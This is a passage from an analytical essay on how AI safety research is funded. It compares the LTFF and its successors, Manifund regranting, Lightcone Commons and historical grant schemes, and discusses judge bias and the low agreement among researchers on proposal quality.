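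His remaining reason was friction with CEA, the host charity. Most LTFF grants fit easily within what CEA could do, but many of those he was keenest on did not. Some were legally complex because they went to individuals or companies, or paid for work close to political advocacy. Others put CEA's reputation at risk. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities".

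Cowen had complained in 2018 that foundation staff censor themselves in this way. Such self-censorship is more surprising in a fund whose managers decided mostly alone. The law allowed a public charity like CEA to make such grants but made each one slower, and a manager who knows a grant will mean weeks of work for colleagues has a reason not to propose it. Parikh calls this a reasonable trade for CEA, but not one he wants to make himself.

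About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of three-quarters of it to spend on existing applications and similar projects and gave the rest to a successor.

### A successor with no record yet

The LTFF's successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) dates to 11 August 2026. It has a new name because Parikh thinks the LTFF's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for donors, agrees in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It had relied on the LTFF since 2023, but it won't apply its old assessment to the new team, which it plans to evaluate in early 2027. Donors to Emergent Ventures would also have less reason to rely on its record if Cowen retired.

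Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grants programme at a foundation, leads the new fund full time. According to the donation page *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's grants will typically be between $10,000 and $150,000, and rarely above $300,000. It started with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000, so its size will depend on how much it raises.

EA Funds promises quick and reliable replies but won't commit to a number of days until it is confident it can meet that target, and it warned that the first months would be slower. It also plans to publish quarterly reports with figures on grant sizes, response times and results, which would restore much of the reporting the LTFF had dropped. The first report is due before the end of 2026 and had apparently not appeared by 5 December.

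Individuals can still apply to the new fund, but it argues that AI safety has plenty of courses and fellowships for people and too few organisations to employ them. It hopes that small early grants will persuade more people to start one. By that standard, a researcher who works well alone for three years is less of a success than one who hires five others. The Thiel Fellowship shifted similarly from backing "individuals" to backing "entrepreneurs".

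### Manifund's regrantors

Manifund, an online funding platform, gives budgets to named experts, called regrantors, who each choose their own grantees. Manifund gave its 2025 regrantors at least $100,000 each. They included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

A regrant usually starts with a conversation. The regrantor then writes a public explanation of the grant, and Manifund's staff check that it is legal, genuine and within the charity's mission. Manifund expected this to take less than two weeks, and according to a Manifund draft from 2025, money can arrive within a week of the recommendation. People can also post a project on the site, where a regrantor may notice it. Unlike a MacArthur nominator, who can only propose candidates, a regrantor both finds candidates and decides whether to fund them.

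Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million. The latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, had 146 grants worth $2.0 million, about half of them for $5,000 or less. The grants include $600 to present a poster in Tokyo and $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research.

Most of the money went elsewhere, and eight projects, mostly organisations or programmes, received about 56% of it. Forethought, a research group, got $365,000 from five regrantors. Hobbhahn gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and said he had meant to fund individuals studying whether AI systems scheme. The Carnegie Institution also set out to find exceptional individuals and ended up funding departments. Finding twenty good people you don't know takes far more work than funding one group whose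 work you already admire.

Manifund comes close to Cowen's wish for many funds with different judges. Suppose each of 22 regrantors has a 10% chance of backing a strange but excellent project. If all of them see it and judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9^22, or 90%. But if each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, that project has a 68% chance of finding a backer. Regrantors read one another's comments and often know the same people, so both figures are too high. Still, adding judges who can each approve a project alone helps bad projects as well as good ones.

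Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites Timaeus, a research group that got its first $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023, as evidence that the programme works. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest that funder had made for AI safety. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because most of the benefit of giving comes from a small number of grants.

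That argument is partly right, because if returns are heavy-tailed, one success can justify all the other grants. But the $160 million is the amount another funder decided to spend, which doesn't measure how much safer AI became, and nobody knows whether Timaeus would have found its first $143,000 somewhere else. Counting the later grant as a result repeats the mistake of crediting the Thiel Fellowship with Ethereum's market value.

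### What safety funders borrowed from Fast Grants

Manifund names Fast Grants and the Future Fund's regranting among its inspirations. OpenAI took the name for its Superalignment Fast Grants. One critic objected that the application form pushed people to think harder about topics the funder considered neglected, when it should have helped the funder learn about the best applicants as quickly as possible. He said that this was how a fast programme becomes like the NIH's.

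In 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure ran Lightspeed Grants, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes an application form that should take one to two hours to complete and a plan for about five evaluators to decide within 60 days. The program received around 600 requests totaling roughly $150 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund put the recommended grants at $9.62 million. One evaluator thought $15 million to $20 million of the requests met his usual standard, so a larger budget would have helped good applicants more than a longer review.

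Lightcone Commons, the LTFF's successor, is handling most of the LTFF's leftover money and has imported many of its applications. According to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, by former LTFF manager Oliver Habryka, evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and funders decide which evaluators to follow and how closely. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost. The first round closed on 22 August 2026 and was due to produce recommendations by 22 October, after which funders had two months to pay. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* confirms that the round is settled.

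Four months is a long time to wait without a salary, so the platform also has direct grantors who can pay at once. Suppose one of them gives a researcher $10,000 in September and the next round awards her $40,000. The first $10,000 of that refills the grantor's budget, and the researcher receives the other $30,000. Grantors therefore run out of money unless their choices do well in the round. None of the five precedents combined a quick decision by one person with a slower check.

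### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who may apply | Who decides | Applications per award | Time to decision | Size | Conditions | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private patrons | Nobody formally; friends make introductions | The patron | Unknown | No timetable | A salary or pension, often for years | Light duties or none | Histories, mostly of successes |
| MacArthur Fellowship | Nobody; secret nominators | Committee, then board | 67–100 nominations | 9 months to several years | $800,000 over five years | None | Surveys of fellows; citations before and after |
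| Thiel Fellowship | People aged 22 or under without a degree | Organisers and judges | At least 200 (2016) | Not published | $250,000 over two years | Leave or skip university | Company values; Newsweek's follow-up |
| Emergent Ventures | Anyone aged 13 or over | Cowen | About 10 (to 2020) | "Promptly" | Median $10,000–$25,000 (2019) | Short report after a year | Winners' names; an admirer's essay |
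| ACX Grants | Individuals and organisations | Alexander, with advisers | 16 (2025) | Occasional rounds | About $41,000 on average | Requests for updates | His review of 73 grants |
| Fast Grants | Scientists running COVID-19 research | Panel of 20; one or two champions | About 25 | 2–14 days | $10,000–$500,000 | Free preprints; monthly paragraph | Survey of recipients; papers |
| LTFF (closed) | Individuals and organisations | Usually one manager and the chair | 3.3 (to March 2023) | Median 29 days | About $35,000 on average (to March 2023) | Charitable purpose; public listing optional | Selected successes |
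| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals and organisations | Full-time staff | Not yet published | Not yet published | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | Public listing unless privacy is needed | None yet |
| Manifund regranting | Anyone can post a project | One regrantor, plus a legal check | Not published | Under two weeks | About half at $5,000 or less | Charitable purpose; reasons made public | Selected successes |
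| Lightcone Commons | Anyone; evaluators can also propose people | Funders, often following evaluators | Not published | About two months | No fixed size | Set by each funder | Too early |

The AI safety schemes most resemble Emergent Ventures and ACX Grants, which also have open calls, small grants, few conditions and one or two people making each decision. The LTFF accepted a far larger share of applicants than any other scheme with published figures, perhaps because few people outside the field had heard of it.

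Government money for AI safety still goes through institutions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received over 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 for full applications and funded 60, or about one in 13 of the initial applications.

### Living on the grant

Fast Grants paid for research by people who already had salaries, while AI safety grants often cover living expenses. Manifund's list includes "General Career Support" ($38,000) and three months of full-time work on software for testing AI models, which received $20,000 in two payments. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes career changes and independent research as typical of the best regrants. Many recipients are early in their careers.

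A late decision harms such people more. EA Funds warns that applicants who can't get money in time may take a secure job or start a PhD instead. A 54-day wait would force someone with six weeks of savings to withdraw, while a professor would only lose some momentum. The case for fast decisions is therefore stronger here than it was for most Fast Grants recipients, even without an emergency.

The money probably also makes more difference to these applicants than to a professor who has other funders. But a grant might set someone back if it keeps her out of a job at an AI safety organisation for a year, because the job would have given her colleagues, training and a reference. The LTFF could have asked the 615 people it turned down in the year to March 2023 what they did next. That group is easily big enough to detect a large difference between rejected applicants and grantees in how many stayed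 in the field.

The Thiel Fellowship is the most useful precedent for AI safety grants to individuals because its first fellows also lived on a stipend away from any institution. Several of them were lonely and depressed, and a grant that provides only money does nothing to prevent that. Goddard's case is also relevant because his rocket flights stopped when the Guggenheims stopped funding him.

The evidence from HHMI and MacArthur applies poorly to AI safety grants for individuals, because their recipients were mostly established and had at least five years of funding. Suppose an independent researcher lives on six-month grants and has a 60% chance of renewing each one. After the first grant, she needs three renewals to reach two years, and her chance of getting them all is 0.6³, or about 22%. She would sensibly pick projects that will look good within five months, which is the opposite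 of what long fellowships are meant to encourage.

### Judges who know the applicants

AI safety is a small field, and its funders and applicants work in the same offices and go to the same conferences. One former LTFF manager decided not to return partly because the money moved mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. When the fund announced that Lightcone Commons would waive its fees on the LTFF's last money, a commenter replied that the bigger problem was that many recipients would still be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

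Manifund's public list shows how this happens. In May 2025 three regrantors gave $5,000 each to the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, which included a fourth regrantor, Thomas Larsen. Larsen and Lauren Mangla later disclosed connections to Lightcone when they gave it money. None of this is improper, and we know about it only because Manifund publishes names and reasons.

Judges who know the applicants are also better informed. A manager who has shared an office with someone for six months knows whether she finishes things, which he couldn't learn from an application form. Charles Lindbergh recommended Goddard after meeting him, and Bruce Ames hired Margie Profet after talking to her. This puts applicants nobody knows at a disadvantage, even though they are the people an open call is supposed to find.

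The closest precedent is the Carnegie Institution, which asked experts to find exceptional people and then funded eight of the experts. Another precedent is the Thiel Fellowship, which recruited through its founder's contacts. MacArthur's remedy of secret referees and letters from outside the candidate's specialty would be hard to copy in a field where most experts could guess who wrote what. Impetus Grants hid applicants' names from its reviewers. This might work for technical proposals from newcomers, but it would do little to hide the identity of a well-known researcher continuing her published work.

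More funders would help only if they brought in new judges. LTFF managers also evaluate for Lightcone Commons, and *Find funding fast* describes a new platform for small AI safety grants that chose three Manifund regrantors as its first reviewers. If five funders each had an independent 20% chance of backing an unusual applicant, she would have a 67% chance of getting at least one grant. If all five relied on the same few people, her chance would stay close to 20%.

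### How far experts agree about safety research

Burbank's critics could check his stoneless plum for themselves, but few people outside AI safety can tell whether a paper on detecting deception in language models is any good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE* that people inside the field often disagree about which research is worth doing. They had an AI model write 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

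Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. Before the discussions, they agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time. Discussion seemed to help only when the first researcher felt strongly confident, raising agreement from 59% to 68%. Those cases made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Discussion hadn't brought the NIH's mock panels closer to one another either.

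To compare the 53% with the earlier studies, we can convert it to a correlation between reviewers. If two reviewers' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the reviewers will put a random pair of proposals in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, so 53% implies an *r* of about 0.09. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a funder would need to average about ten reviewers' scores to reach a reliability of 0.5, close to the 12 reviewers that Forscher and colleagues estimated for the NIH. Two readers, the LTFF's usual number, would have a reliability of 0.17. With so few proposals, the true *r* could easily be zero or twice this estimate.

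The test was harsh in some ways. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been more alike than real applications, some of which are hopeless. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and thought this too short to form a considered opinion. Fast Grants reviewers, however, spent less time than that on most applications.

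The researchers agreed more often on clear cases. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of those choices. On a stricter measure, which covers only 50 of the pairs, agreement was 83%. So experts can usually tell a very good proposal from a poor one, as grant reviewers in other fields can, but whether an applicant near the funding line gets a grant depends heavily on who reads her proposal.

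AI models can't yet choose reliably between proposals. The best model tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range expected by chance. Fable 5 reached 69% when the paired proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models tended to favour the more direct answer, despite instructions not to.

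The test also left out the person who would do the work. A funder who can't rank ideas may still be able to recognise a careful researcher, which would favour Cowen's approach, but nobody has run a similar test on judgements of people in this field. Fast Grants' quick panel is a weaker precedent because its reviewers knew what a useful coronavirus test would look like, whereas safety researchers disagree about which dangers are real and which methods will still work on stronger models. Burbank's grant suggests that a funder who can't judge the results should at least require notes, code and data that someone else can judge later.

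### No market or prize to settle it

Investors valued Figma and trials tested fluvoxamine, so both were judged, if imperfectly, by people who hadn't chosen the grantee. A successful AI safety grant may help prevent a disaster, but no one would be able to observe that it had. Even a popular method may fail on the systems it was meant for.

Funders therefore fall back on what other people in the field think. They count a later grant, as with Timaeus, or a job at a respected laboratory as success. Under Lightcone Commons's rules, a direct grantor gets her money back when later evaluators like the same project. This is a real check, but it is partly circular. If the field is mistaken about which research matters, grantors who share its view will have their budgets refilled, while those who were right will run out of money.

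Different funders can also claim the same success. The LTFF's former chair listed the prediction market Manifold among its great grants, and it is also one of Scott Alexander's five accomplishments. Both funders did fund it, but adding up their lists would count it twice.

Outside checks are rare. In 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators of work on global catastrophes, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready to be assessed.

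Cowen's defence of the single judge assumes that a bad grant wastes only money. In AI safety, a bad grant can do worse damage, for instance by publicising a dangerous technique or discrediting a policy campaign. Nathan Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, worries that the field has returned to the freewheeling regranting of 2022, and asks which grants from that period did the most harm. Lightcone Commons gives funders no way to block one another's grants. Cowen's argument applies well to research whose failure would waste only money, but grants that could do wider harm justify some kind of veto, even though it will sometimes stop a good project.

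Of these precedents, safety funders could most easily copy Scott Alexander's published follow-up. Readers could see how he reached his verdicts and argue with them, though the follow-up didn't settle which grants had mattered.
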